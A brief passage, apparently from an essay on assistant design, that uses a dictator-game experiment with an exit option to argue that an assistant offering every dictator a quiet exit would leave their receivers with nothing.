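The answer also affects the receiver. An assistant that treated audiences as a source of pressure, and offered every dictator a quiet exit, would give many of them what they chose in the experiment. This would satisfy all 17 dictators who had planned to give something and then left, but their receivers would get nothing.
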